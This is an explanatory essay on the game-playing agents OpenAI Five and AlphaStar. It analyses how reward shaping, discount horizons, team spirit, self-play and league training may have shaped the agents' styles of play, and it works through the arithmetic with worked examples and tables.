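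Small leads could still add up to a large reward. Suppose each hero on one team collects 440 gold a minute for 45 minutes, while each of their opponents collects 400. After the subtraction and the decay, but before any discounting, this 10% lead is worth about 4.2 points to each hero, nearly as much as the win.

### How much a win counted

The bonus for winning comes at the very end of the game, so discounting reduces it more than any other reward. At a horizon of H seconds, a reward t seconds away counts for about e^(−t/H) of its full amount. The discount factor γ rose from 0.9978 to 0.9998 as OpenAI Five's horizon lengthened, and the 5-point bonus was worth:

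| Horizon | Win in 2 minutes | Win in 10 minutes | Win in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds (OpenAI Five at the start) | 0.68 | 0.0002 | Practically 0 |
| 180 seconds (Rerun at the start) | 2.57 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |
| 360 seconds (Rerun at the end) | 3.58 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 840 seconds (OpenAI Five at the end) | 4.33 | 2.45 | 0.59 |

With a horizon of 180 seconds, destroying a barracks at 30 minutes is worth about seven times as much as winning ten minutes later, but with a horizon of 840 seconds, the win is worth almost twice as much as the barracks.

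Few decisions settle a game on their own, though, so it's more useful to ask what a better chance of winning was worth. A win is worth 10 points more than a loss, but discounting cuts that to 4.9 points if the game ends in ten minutes and the horizon is 840 seconds. Suppose a team can either take a barracks now or retreat and regroup, and regrouping gives it the better chance of winning. If the barracks and the result were the only rewards at stake, regrouping would earn more reward only if it raised that chance by over 26 percentage points. At a horizon of 180 seconds, with the game still ending in ten minutes, a win is worth only 0.36 points more than a loss, so taking the barracks would earn more however much regrouping helped.

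This calculation exaggerates the conflict because it leaves out other rewards. A team that is about to win usually collects more gold and destroys more towers, and taking a barracks usually helps it win. Strong moves therefore tended to earn OpenAI Five many rewards besides the final bonus.

Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training at several different horizons. Longer horizons gave a higher win rate against the original agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains became smaller. This may be because a longer horizon gives more weight to winning, but it also gives more weight to gold and towers several minutes away, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus for winning.

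Rerun is evidence that an agent could play well without the win bonus dominating its reward. It won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, even though its horizon had reached only 360 seconds. With that horizon, a win ten minutes away is worth less than 160 gold. The version that beat amateur teams in June 2018 also played well despite a bug in its reward, which gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25. The bug may rarely have had an effect, because heroes reach that level late, and the four games that this version played on 6 June lasted between 15 and 32 minutes.

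### Extra rewards that leave the best strategy unchanged

Rewarding progress can easily teach an agent the wrong thing. In one early experiment, a program learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for moving towards its goal, so it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of shaped rewards to a property those rewards lacked. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might express how promising the state looks. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

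F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves back. In the bicycle example, each lap would end at the same potential it started with, so riding in circles would no longer earn a net reward.

To see why this leaves the best strategy unchanged, add up the extra rewards for a whole game that passes through states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_N. With discounting, the total is

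(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

When the discounted extra rewards are added up, the potentials of all states between the first and last cancel. If every final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent can't influence. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the potentials are 0, 2, 1 and 0, the three extra rewards are 1.8, −1.1 and −1. After discounting, they are 1.8, −0.99 and −0.81, which add up to zero.

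The extra rewards therefore change *when* the agent receives credit, which can speed up learning, but they don't change which strategy earns the most. Potential-based shaping also gives the agent no reason to prefer one style of play over another if both earn the same original reward, because they also earn the same total with shaping.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any change without this form, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make an inferior strategy the best one in some environment. A designer who uses a different kind of shaping therefore loses the general guarantee, but the reward may still be harmless in a particular game.

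The guarantee extends to games with several agents, where it means that shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014), each player i has its own potential, Φᵢ, and the players' interests need not be opposed. The single-agent proof carries over because each player faces a single-agent problem when the other players' strategies are held fixed. Shaping therefore doesn't change any player's best replies, so the equilibria stay the same. This holds however many of the agents receive shaping, according to *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

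But a game can have many equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. *SAT-MARL* (2020), a paper on training several agents to follow specifications, notes that potential-based shaping can improve or worsen the agents' performance, depending on the game and the chosen potential. So even a reward with the full guarantee could change the agents' style by guiding them to a different equilibrium.

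### Why the guarantee doesn't cover OpenAI Five

Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping but state that its guarantees don't apply. The clearest reason is the reward for gold. A hero receives 0.006 points for each unit of gold it gains, and it keeps those points when it spends or loses the gold. A hero that gains 300 gold, loses it by dying, and then gains another 300 has received 3.6 points. Under a potential based on current gold, it would have received 1.8, because it holds only 300 gold.

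The health term comes much closer to a potential. If x is the fraction of health a hero has left, its health is worth

2 × (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2

and the hero receives the change in this value. Falling from full health to half costs 0.56 points, and losing the other half costs 1.44, so a hero that is already weak has more to lose from each further injury. When the hero heals, it gets the points back.

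A hero that loses health and then heals doesn't regain all the reward it lost, because both the discount and the decay make later rewards smaller. If a hero falls to half health early in the game and recovers a minute later, the recovery returns about 68% of the lost reward at a horizon of 180 seconds and 88% at 840 seconds. Under the formula of Ng and colleagues, the injured hero would end up with the same total extra reward as one that had stayed at full health, but OpenAI's reward gives slightly more to the hero that stayed healthy.

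This difference may not matter much in practice. The agents in *SAT-MARL* also received shaping without a discount, although they learned with one, and the paper judged the effect negligible in its tests.

The building rewards also fall outside the guarantee, for a different reason. A destroyed tower never returns, so a team can't collect its reward twice. But the cancellation in the proof works only if the potential is the same at the end of every game, so training would have had to take back the building rewards when the game ended. It didn't, so a team that took a barracks at 30 minutes and then lost still received 1.3 points more reward than one that lost without taking it.

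*ARMS* (2026) gives a looser condition for games without chance. Two rewards lead to the same equilibria if, for each agent, they rank every possible course of the game in the same order. Dota 2 involves chance, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but OpenAI Five's reward would fail this condition too. At the 840-second horizon, a win after 45 minutes is worth only 0.20 points when discounted to the start of the game, and a loss −0.20. If rewards aren't shared and everything else is equal, a hero that gains an extra 100 gold at the start and later loses scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, more than the 0.2 it would score by forgoing the gold and winning.

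### Team spirit

A hero's reward also depended on how its teammates did. If ρ is the reward a hero earns by itself and ρ̄ is the average for its team, then the hero's final reward is

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

The weight τ is called *team spirit*. At τ = 0, each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1, all five receive the same reward.

Suppose one hero dies, which costs it 1 point, so that a teammate can gain 300 gold, which pays 1.8. Leave aside the enemy's rewards and any loss of health. The team average is (1.8 − 1)/5 = 0.16, so the dying hero receives

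−(1 − τ) + 0.16τ = −1 + 1.16τ

This is positive only if τ is above about 0.86. The team as a whole gains 0.8 points whatever the value of τ, but below 0.86 the hero that has to die is worse off. The table shows what each hero receives, and how much gold the teammate would have to gain before the death paid off for the hero that died:

| Team spirit | Dying hero | Teammate with the gold | Each other hero | Gold needed |
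|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.65 | 1.31 | 0.05 | Over 2,100 |
| 0.8 | −0.07 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 375 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 167 |

OpenAI Five's team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1.0 over its training. Rerun's stopped at 0.8 because Rerun had already reached OpenAI Five's level, so the final Rerun agent would still have had a slight incentive against the 300-gold trade. OpenAI's June 2018 account describes a rise from 0 to 1, but for an earlier version, from before the ten-month run began.

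Raising team spirit (τ) from 0.3 to 1 also made wins, towers and barracks almost four times as important to a hero relative to its own gold, even though the reward table stayed the same. Every hero on a team already receives the full reward for a win or a tower, so averaging these rewards across the team makes no difference. The reward for gold goes only to the hero who gains it, so averaging reduces that hero's share. If only one hero gains 300 gold, its reward for that gold is 1.37 points at τ = 0.3 but 0.36 at τ = 1.

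### Why team spirit started low

Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted a team spirit of 1, because the heroes win or lose together. They started lower because sharing rewards makes it harder for each hero to learn which of its actions helped. A hero that makes a mistake while a teammate gets a kill may receive a reward for the mistake.

At τ = 1, a fifth of a hero's reward comes from its own play. If the five heroes' own rewards vary independently and by the same amount, the random variation from its four teammates is then twice as large as the variation from its own results. At τ = 0.3, the variation from teammates is only about a sixth as large as the hero's own. The heroes' results are linked in real games, so these figures are rough, but a low τ clearly gives each hero more direct feedback on its own fighting.

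Berner and colleagues also compared training runs with different levels of team spirit. They measured strength with TrueSkill, a rating system in which an agent that acts at random scores 0 and an agent with a lead of 8.3 points wins about 80% of games. The run with a team spirit of 0 learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, but a team spirit of 0.5 was best by 150 to 175.

This supports starting low and then increasing team spirit, but it doesn't show that 1 is the best final value. The version that beat OG had a rating of 254, far above the range of the experiment, and the researchers only hypothesize that a team spirit of 1 is better later in training. The experiment also measured how fast the agents learned, not how they played. Team spirit could plausibly affect style, as reward sharing did in Ševčík's zombie game, but testing this in Dota 2 would require recording the heroes' behaviour.

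### Signs that the reward and winning diverged

OpenAI briefly tried to use team spirit to vary how its agent played. Each training game used one of four team spirit values, picked at random and given to the agent as an input. Berner and colleagues hoped this would produce styles ranging from very selfish to very selfless. They soon decided that it wasn't helping and fixed the value, but the 128 numbers that had represented team spirit remained in the network.

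Much later, a team member found that setting all 128 numbers to zero made the agent stronger. The altered version won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one but earned about the same shaped reward. The researchers believe training missed the improvement because it could detect a change only through the reward.

This is the most direct evidence that OpenAI Five could become better at winning without earning more reward. But it's a single accidental finding, and nobody knows why zero was special. Random changes to the same numbers always made the agent worse. A 55% win rate is also a small advantage, so the shaped reward was a good but imperfect guide to winning in this case.

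Another accident may have involved team spirit. Rerun's reward and rating began to fall when its heroes started using the Divine Rapier, an expensive item that drops when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. When OpenAI repeated the training without the item, the agent kept improving. The original OpenAI Five had not had this problem.

Berner and colleagues suspect that timing made the difference, because the original run added the Rapier only after team spirit had reached 1. An item that changes hands can make rewards less predictable, which may make it harder for the agent to estimate how good a position is. When all five heroes share their rewards, it matters less which of them has the item, although losing it to the enemy still matters. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require adding the Rapier at different levels of team spirit while keeping everything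 else the same.

### Reward sharing in later team-game agents

Later developers found other ways to give each team member useful feedback. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent trained to play Honor of Kings, a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2. The agent won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams.

Their reward table gives 1 point for a kill and 1 point for an *assist* (helping a teammate make a kill), with no team-spirit weight. Two heroes that cooperate on a kill can therefore both get a full point, while a hero on the other side of the map gets nothing. OpenAI Five's final table had no entry for assists, so it relied on team spirit to spread the reward for a kill.

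Ye and colleagues also split the agent's value estimate into five parts, which separately predicted rewards from gathering resources, kills and deaths, damage, attacking buildings, and winning. This made the agent stronger. Separate estimates can make it easier to learn which events an action leads to, even when the total reward is noisy. But winning had a modest weight here too. Destroying the enemy base earned 2.5 points, and with a discount factor of 0.998, a win 500 steps away was worth about 0.92 points, slightly less than an immediate kill.

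*TiZero* (2023) describes an agent that controls the ten outfield players of a football team in a computer simulation. All teammates received the same reward from the start, as with a team spirit of 1, and the other team received the opposite amount. Since players got no individual rewards, the developers made early learning easier by starting with weak opponents and placing the players and the ball close to the opponents' goal, so that the players scored often. They made the game harder as the players improved.

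Goals also outweighed the other terms in TiZero's reward by more than winning did in OpenAI Five's. A goal was worth 1 point, while keeping the ball for all 3,000 steps of a match would have earned only 0.3. Smaller rewards and penalties still encouraged a particular way of playing. The team gained 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal and lost 0.001 when its players stood too close together.

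TiZero passed the ball 19.2 times per match on average, compared with 7.0 for TiKick, the strongest earlier system. *TiZero* presents this as evidence of teamwork, and it may well be, but the agents were rewarded directly for passing. Finding out how much of the passing came from sharing rewards would require training the same team without the reward for passes.

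## Which of OpenAI Five's habits came from its reward?

Nobody has traced any of OpenAI Five's habits to a particular entry in its reward table. Berner and colleagues call the style "likely influenced by our shaped reward function", but their experiments measured their agents' strength, not their style of play. The closest thing to a test is one small training run that rewarded only winning. It suggests that agents can learn to fight as a group without the extra rewards, though strong early play may depend on them.

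### How the style changed

In June 2018, OpenAI reported that its agent repeatedly gave up the lane it could defend most easily to control the enemy's easiest lane. Its heroes also grouped to attack towers before the opponents could organise a response. The agent gave support heroes more early gold than human teams usually do, so the team's damage peaked sooner.

That August, the agent beat a team of five strong players, four of them former professionals, in games lasting about 22 and 25 minutes (OpenAI, 2018). Fogged, one of the five, said afterwards that it "would just instantly start attacking" (PC Gamer, *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*). Later that month, the agent lost two games to professionals, and The Wire observed that its heroes "seemed reluctant to split up".

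Berner and colleagues write that early versions of OpenAI Five won quickly or lost slowly, and the match lengths they list fit that description. In the 12 listed games up to August 2018, all seven wins took less than 32 minutes and all five losses took more than 35. The humans surrendered in five of the seven wins, which shortened those games. In October, OpenAI Five won two games of more than 48 minutes, so by then it could also win slowly.

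Berner and colleagues describe three ways the final agent played differently from humans. It moved heroes around the map more often, judged well when a hero with little health should attack, and was quicker to use up items and abilities with a long *cooldown* (the wait before a hero can use an ability again).

The final agent won its two games against OG in 38 and 21 minutes. In LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI*, OG's player JerAx described constant pressure and fights in which the AI outnumbered his team. He also thought it gave towers higher priority than humans do.

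JerAx's account differs from Berner and colleagues' paper on two points. The paper describes an agent that concentrated resources in its strongest heroes, while JerAx saw it spread gold across the team. The paper also describes an agent that avoided fights when behind, while JerAx thought it took more risks then. He played only two games against it, and he was comparing it with professional teams, which may concentrate gold even more. OpenAI published replays of the match, so anyone could settle the first point for those games by counting each hero's gold.

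### An agent rewarded only for winning

In the sparse-reward run, Berner and colleagues removed the other 20 entries from the reward table and trained a new agent on the win or loss alone. They also lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to one hour. At the start of a 45-minute game, the result counts for about 47% of its full amount with a one-hour horizon, but less than a millionth with a 180-second one. With the shorter horizon, the agent could have learned almost nothing about the opening.

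The agent trained without the shaped reward learned much more slowly than one trained with it. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. OpenAI's hand-written bot, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, was rated about 100. When the researchers watched the agent's games, it seemed less effective at the beginning but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end.

Agents can learn to fight together late in the game without any reward for kills, gold or towers. The game itself may give them enough reason to, because a team has to break into a defended base to win.

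The new agent's weak early play is harder to interpret. OpenAI Five's early aggression may have depended on the extra rewards, or the new agent may not yet have learned the opening. The result of a game is poor evidence of whether an early move was good, because so much happens after it.

One small run can't separate these explanations. The horizon changed along with the reward, and so did the opponents, because they were copies of the new agent. Twenty entries were also removed at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. A better experiment would train several agents with each reward, all with a one-hour horizon, and compare their fights at the same TrueSkill rating. Four runs of the ordinary small-scale setup differed by only about 2 TrueSkill points, but there is no matching figure for how much their styles differed.

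OpenAI's earlier work provides a clearer example of a habit that didn't need its own reward. In *creep blocking*, a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down. OpenAI first taught this to an agent for one-against-one games by rewarding it directly. Later, a two-against-two agent learned creep blocking without a special reward. A reward can therefore teach one agent a habit that another agent learns without it.

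### Matching the habits to the reward table

| Habit | Possible link to the reward | Status of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated fights late in the game | Gold and experience from kills | Tested in one small run, where the fights appeared without these rewards |
| Large fights early in the game | The same rewards, with a short horizon | Plausible |
| All five heroes staying in one lane | Lane penalty, which OpenAI added to prevent this | Tested only for its effect on strength |
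| Early attacks on towers | Tower rewards | Plausible |
| Concentrating gold in the strongest heroes | Gold reward, shared through team spirit | Plausible |
| Frequent movement between lanes | Lane penalty | Unsupported |
| Well-judged attacks at low health | Health curve | Unsupported |
| Ready use of healing items | Health reward | Plausible, but a script may explain it |
| Ready use of long-cooldown abilities | Mana reward | Unsupported |
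| Paying to revive heroes early | Heroes keep the reward for gold they spend | Plausible |

**Early fights.** Suppose a hero can either get a kill now, worth 1.8 points, or gather gold and earn 4 points five minutes later. After discounting and the decay of rewards over the course of the game, the later reward is worth 0.02 points at OpenAI Five's first horizon of 60 seconds, but 2.2 points at its last horizon of 840 seconds. The same reward table would therefore favour the kill at the start of training and the gold at the end.

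This matches the change in style, but the agent was also becoming more skilled, which could also explain the change. The horizon experiment, in which longer horizons raised a skilled agent's win rate, could have helped separate the two explanations, but Berner and colleagues report only the win rates, not whether the agents with longer horizons fought less often.

At one stage of the project, the five heroes stayed together in a single lane and fought anyone who approached. Berner and colleagues explain that this earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the resources of the other lanes. They added the lane penalty to break the habit, but when they later trained agents with and without it, they found little difference in strength. The paper doesn't report whether this was because the heroes no longer grouped this way or because grouping did little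 harm.

**Movement between lanes.** The penalty discouraged heroes from leaving their assigned lanes, so it doesn't directly explain why they later moved between lanes so much. It may have helped indirectly, since the random assignments gave every hero practice in different lanes. Another likely source is the information the agent received, because the five copies of the network saw nearly everything visible to their team at once, while human players have to check the map and talk to each other. JerAx said that OG found it hard to communicate under so much pressure.

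Destroying a tower gave every hero on the team at least as much reward as gaining 375 gold. In 2018, OpenAI took the heroes' group attacks on towers as evidence of long-term planning, because the heroes gave up short-term gold to make them. The tower rewards weaken that argument, since a team could earn them within about a minute.

The reward can't explain every preference about towers, though. A member of OpenAI's team, answering questions on Reddit as nadipity, said the agent played somewhat differently from the two corners of the map. From one corner, for example, it put too much effort into taking a particular outer tower. The network and the reward were the same on both sides, so the difference must involve something else, perhaps the map, which isn't perfectly symmetrical.

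At low team spirit, each hero had more reason to keep gold for itself. At full team spirit, the heroes shared the reward for gold equally, so giving more gold to the strongest heroes helped only if they used it better later. OpenAI Five at first gave its support heroes a lot of gold, then shifted more of it to its strongest heroes. This change fits the rise in team spirit, but better play could also explain it.

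**Low health.** The health curve penalizes further injury more heavily when a hero is weak, but a weak hero also loses less by dying. A hero loses about 1.8 points by dying from 20% health and 3 points from full health, including 1 point for the death itself. The curve could therefore encourage either caution or boldness, and Berner and colleagues never varied it. A more likely reason for the good timing of these attacks is that OpenAI Five received every visible hero's exact health at each step, which humans have to look up.

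The health reward gave heroes a slight incentive to heal early. But a script also bought healing items and, until a certain point in the game, replaced each one after use. According to nadipity, heroes often immediately used items they didn't want, especially when they had no room for them. A human player who had to decide whether to buy a replacement might have waited to use the item.

The same shortage of room may explain why OpenAI Five sometimes placed several *wards* (items that reveal part of the map) in the same spot. One of nadipity's colleagues suggested that it was making space for more valuable items.

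The reward table had no entry for using an ability with a long cooldown. Most abilities use mana, and a hero that used up all its mana temporarily lost 0.75 points, so the reward slightly discouraged using them. The habit could have come from self-play if heroes that held an ability back tended to lose fights against copies that used theirs at once, but nobody has tested this.

In Dota 2, a player can pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, which is called a *buyback*. OpenAI Five used one early in a game against OG. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote during the match that humans in test games had laughed at such buybacks and then lost. According to Player.One, he said the AI generally favours short-term gains.

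The reward table fits this explanation, because a hero kept the points for its gold after spending it. A buyback therefore didn't directly reduce its points, although it left less gold for items. A script controlled buybacks until December 2018, when the agent took over. Berner and colleagues thank a contributor for a "buyback saving strategy", so human planning may still have played a part.

### Couriers, heroes and past opponents

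The agent's early pressure may also have come from the rules of its first public matches. Until August 2018, each hero had its own courier, which the enemy couldn't kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) states that the extra couriers "led Five to develop its signature high-pressure playstyle", because heroes who kept receiving healing items didn't have to retreat. In one of the August games, a courier brought a healing item to one of Five's heroes just as the player MoonMeander was about to kill it, and the hero used the item instantly.

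OpenAI then switched to the normal rule of one courier per team, and eight months later JerAx still described intense pressure. So the habit could continue without the extra couriers, but they may have started it. OpenAI kept training the same network after the change, so the agent could have kept what it had learned under the old rule.

The choice of heroes also affected what spectators saw. OpenAI picked heroes at random in training, but in many of the matches a search program chose the heroes with the best estimated chance of winning, which were probably those that suited the agent's existing style. When an audience deliberately gave it a bad team in August 2018, it lost. The pool contained only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI had started with ones it thought would be easy to learn, such as those that attack from a distance. The agent's style may not work with the full set.

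Playing against older versions of itself could also have shaped OpenAI Five's style. It did this in 20% of training games, and each older version became less likely to be chosen every time the current one beat it. Versions that could still win stayed in use longer, so the agent had to remain able to counter what they did well. This could have discouraged reckless early fights, but Berner and colleagues don't report a run without past opponents for comparison.

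### Would the same style appear again?

Rerun's games could have helped answer this question. OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch over about two months in 2019, using roughly a fifth of the computing power used to train the original OpenAI Five. Rerun had one courier per team from the beginning, so early pressure in its games would have shown that the habit could develop without the extra couriers.

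Berner and colleagues report that Rerun and the original agent came to make similar forecasts about a game against OG. They don't report when Rerun's heroes fought, how often they changed lanes or which heroes received the gold. Rerun clearly differed in one habit, its use of the Divine Rapier, which caused a decline that the original run had avoided.

A fair comparison of styles would use an earlier copy of Rerun, because the final one was much stronger than the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG. That version was rated 254. Rerun was rated 245 after 33 days and 258 after 42, so a copy from between those dates should be close in strength. If that copy played the same way as the version that beat OG, the style would be unlikely to come from chance or from the many changes during the original run. The comparison still wouldn't show whether the reward was responsible, because both agents had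 the same reward table.

### What the public games add

After the OG match, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, in an event called Arena, to find out whether people could reliably beat it. Of the 3,193 teams that took part, 29 won at least once. They won 42 of the 7,257 games, or about 1% of the games that the humans didn't abandon.

One team beat OpenAI Five ten times, and three others won three games in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). A team with a 1% chance of winning each game would have a one-in-a-million chance of winning any given three in a row. These teams must have been unusually strong or have found something that worked repeatedly. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that two teams seemed to have figured out the best strategy, but the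 winning tactics don't appear to be well documented. ONE Esports reports that the first team to win, the Thai professional team Alpha Red, took 45 minutes and was accused of cheating.

JerAx said in an interview that human teams facing a stronger group usually split up and attack in several places, and he thought OG had been too willing to fight. If replays show that the successful Arena teams won by splitting up, OpenAI Five's group fighting would look more like a habit that its self-play opponents had rarely punished than something the game requires. GamesBeat reports that OpenAI planned to use the Arena games to study how much the agent relied on large-scale decisions and how much on opportunistic plays. The paper that followed in December 2019 gives the Arena results but no such analysis.

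## Did AlphaStar's strategies come from human games or from its league?

AlphaStar's strategies came from both human games and its league. Human games gave it its first strategies, and training kept pulling it back towards human play. In the league, agents kept the strategies that won and largely dropped the rest, so the final agents used fewer kinds of units than agents that had only imitated humans. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) also credits both human data and the league. But it's hard to tell how much either contributed to a particular habit, because every agent in the league started by imitating humans.

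### What AlphaStar took from human games

The 971,000 recorded games came from players in the top 22%. Vinyals and colleagues trained one network for each race to predict what these players did. They then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, close to the ratings AlphaStar later reached. The resulting imitation agent could build every unit in the game and varied its play from game to game.

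The strategy statistic, z, combines a player's build order (the first 20 buildings and units they made) with a record of which units, buildings, upgrades and special effects appeared at any time in the game. During imitation, the network usually received the z of the game it was copying, so it learned how a game with that opening and those units tends to continue. In 10% of cases the researchers left z blank, which taught the network to play without a specified strategy as well.

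In the league, only the main agents received a z and the pseudo-rewards for following it. Vinyals and colleagues measured how closely these agents followed the build order with the *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. If the human built A, B, C and D, and AlphaStar built A, C and D, the distance is 1, because inserting B makes the sequences match. For the other part of z, they used the *Hamming distance*, the number of entries on which two lists differ. If the human used tanks but no aircraft and AlphaStar used aircraft but no tanks, the distance is 2.

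The penalty for leaving human-like play applied even when the pseudo-rewards were switched off. Suppose the imitation agent would start building aircraft 10% of the time in some situation, and the main agent's rate has fallen to 1%. The penalty pushes that rate back up, although the reward for winning can push it down harder.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019), which announced the final version, explains that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so an agent that plays whatever currently wins most will concentrate on the easy ones. Suppose an agent wins 50% of its games with ground units and 40% with aircraft, but with enough practice could win 60% with ground units and 70% with aircraft. It will build ground units, get better at using them, and have even less reason to try aircraft.

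The agents played without z on Battle.net, StarCraft II's public ranking system, so those games show which strategies AlphaStar used when it was free to choose, but not which ones it would have found without learning from human games.

### How the league chose opponents

Twelve agents trained at the same time for 44 days. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The league regularly saved copies of these agents as fixed opponents, and by the end it contained almost 900 players.

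| Type of agent | Opponents | When the league saved a copy | Return to the imitation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents in 35% of games, past players in the rest | About every 11 hours | Never |
| Main exploiter | Main agents, or their past versions if the current ones were too strong | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after about 22 hours | Every time |
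| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after about 11 hours | 25% of the time |

When a main agent played past players, the league favoured the ones it found difficult. If x is the main agent's chance of beating an opponent, the league picked that opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p

The power p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose p is 2 and a main agent beats three past players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it meets them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. An opponent it always beats has a weight of zero.

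A single unusual opponent can therefore have a large effect. If a main agent beats each of 99 past players 90% of the time but beats one exploiter only 20% of the time, it plays that exploiter in 39% of these games. If every player were equally likely to be chosen, the exploiter would appear in 1% of the games, and losing to it would have little effect on the main agent's training.

DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise. A friend who uses the same surprise attack in every game may lose to most people but still reveal a weakness in the player's strategy. Exploiters could specialise in the same way because they only had to beat their targets.

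Main exploiters went back to the imitation agent whenever the league saved a copy of one, so each new exploiter had less than a day to turn human-like play into something that could beat the main agents. Any attack it found came from the league but was developed from human play, which makes it hard to assign AlphaStar's strategies to one source or the other.

### Training without human data or exploiters

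Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the system in smaller experiments, with Protoss agents on one map. Each experiment ran for at most 10 billion steps, about 5% of a main agent's full training. They rated the results on an Elo scale where a bot that does nothing scores 0:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
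| The same, with the penalty for leaving human-like play | 1,400 |
| The same, with z as well | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data was weaker than the game's built-in Very Easy bot, which scored 418, so comparing its style with AlphaStar's would not tell us much. The experiment is strong evidence that AlphaStar needed human games to become competent in a reasonable time, but a longer run could have produced a stronger agent.

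Reinforcement learning raised the imitation agent's rating by only 84 points when nothing kept the agent close to human play. Adding a penalty for departing from human play raised it by another 380. This fits DeepMind's explanation that an agent trained without such a penalty concentrates on a few easy strategies, but the experiment recorded only ratings, not the strategies the agents used.

In the experiments that changed only the opponents, an agent that played all past versions equally often reached a rating of 1,143, and one that played the difficult versions more often reached 1,273. An agent that played only its latest version (pure self-play) reached 1,519, and one that split its games evenly between self-play and difficult past versions reached 1,540. Although the pure self-play agent was nearly as strong as the one trained on the mixture, on average over training it won only 46%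 of games against the past version it did worst against, compared with about 70% for the other methods.

Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating further, from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By the researchers' rating formula, this 284-point gain means that the agent trained with both kinds of exploiter should win about 76% of games against the one trained with neither.

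Some of this gain may come from the choice of test opponents, which included 20 early league exploiters from the full league. An agent that had already trained with exploiters would be better prepared for them. But the gain is large, and leagues with exploiters also did better in a separate test of whole leagues against each other.

Besides the human games and the league, the cap on AlphaStar's actions per minute may have affected which strategies it learned. When Vinyals and colleagues relaxed the cap, AlphaStar's rating fell. They suggest that the faster agent may have spent its training on controlling units precisely instead of learning varied strategies.

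### Why the exploiters formed so many cycles

Vinyals and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three players beats the next in at least 70% of games. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

The league contained more exploiters than main agents, which exaggerates the contrast. At the rate the league saved copies, the main agents produced about 285 of the 900 players. Still, if the count covers the whole league, groups of three that included an exploiter formed cycles nearly 500 times as often as groups of only main agents, roughly one in 40 compared with one in 19,000.

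The exploiters evidently learned specialised attacks that beat some players and lost to others. Among the main agents, newer versions consistently beat older ones, so the final agents' habits are unlikely to be a temporary stage in a cycle. The small number of cycles doesn't show that the main agents knew many strategies, though, because agents that all used the same strategy with increasing skill would also produce few cycles.

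### The January and October versions

Many of the best-known descriptions of AlphaStar's play concern an earlier version. It beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each in matches that DeepMind announced in January 2019. The two versions differ in ways that matter for style:

| | January 2019 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races and maps | Protoss only, on one map | All three races, on four maps |
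| Time in the league | Up to 14 days | 44 days |
| Objectives | Different for each agent | Winning, with pseudo-rewards for following z in the main agents |
| View of the game | All visible units on the map at once | Through a camera, like a human player |

In its January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, DeepMind said that each agent had its own learning objective. One agent might have to beat a particular rival, and another might have to beat many rivals while building more of a certain unit. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, Irpan describes these objectives as slightly different reward functions.

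The match against MaNa also used a different agent in every game. This partly explains the "different strategies across almost every game" that impressed him, so the variety doesn't show that any one agent varied its play. In October, by contrast, a single network played each race.

Early in the January league, agents favoured quick, risky attacks. Some used Photon Cannons, defensive towers that a player can also build beside the enemy's base. Others used Dark Templars, invisible fighters. As training went on, the agents gave up these attacks and built stronger economies, and some crowded their bases with extra workers. Others sacrificed two Oracles, which are aircraft, to disrupt the opponent's workers.

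The league probably explains much of the decline in early attacks. A surprise attack loses its value once opponents learn to stop it, and every agent in the league had a reason to learn this. The attacks themselves didn't necessarily come from the league, because human players used them long before AlphaStar.

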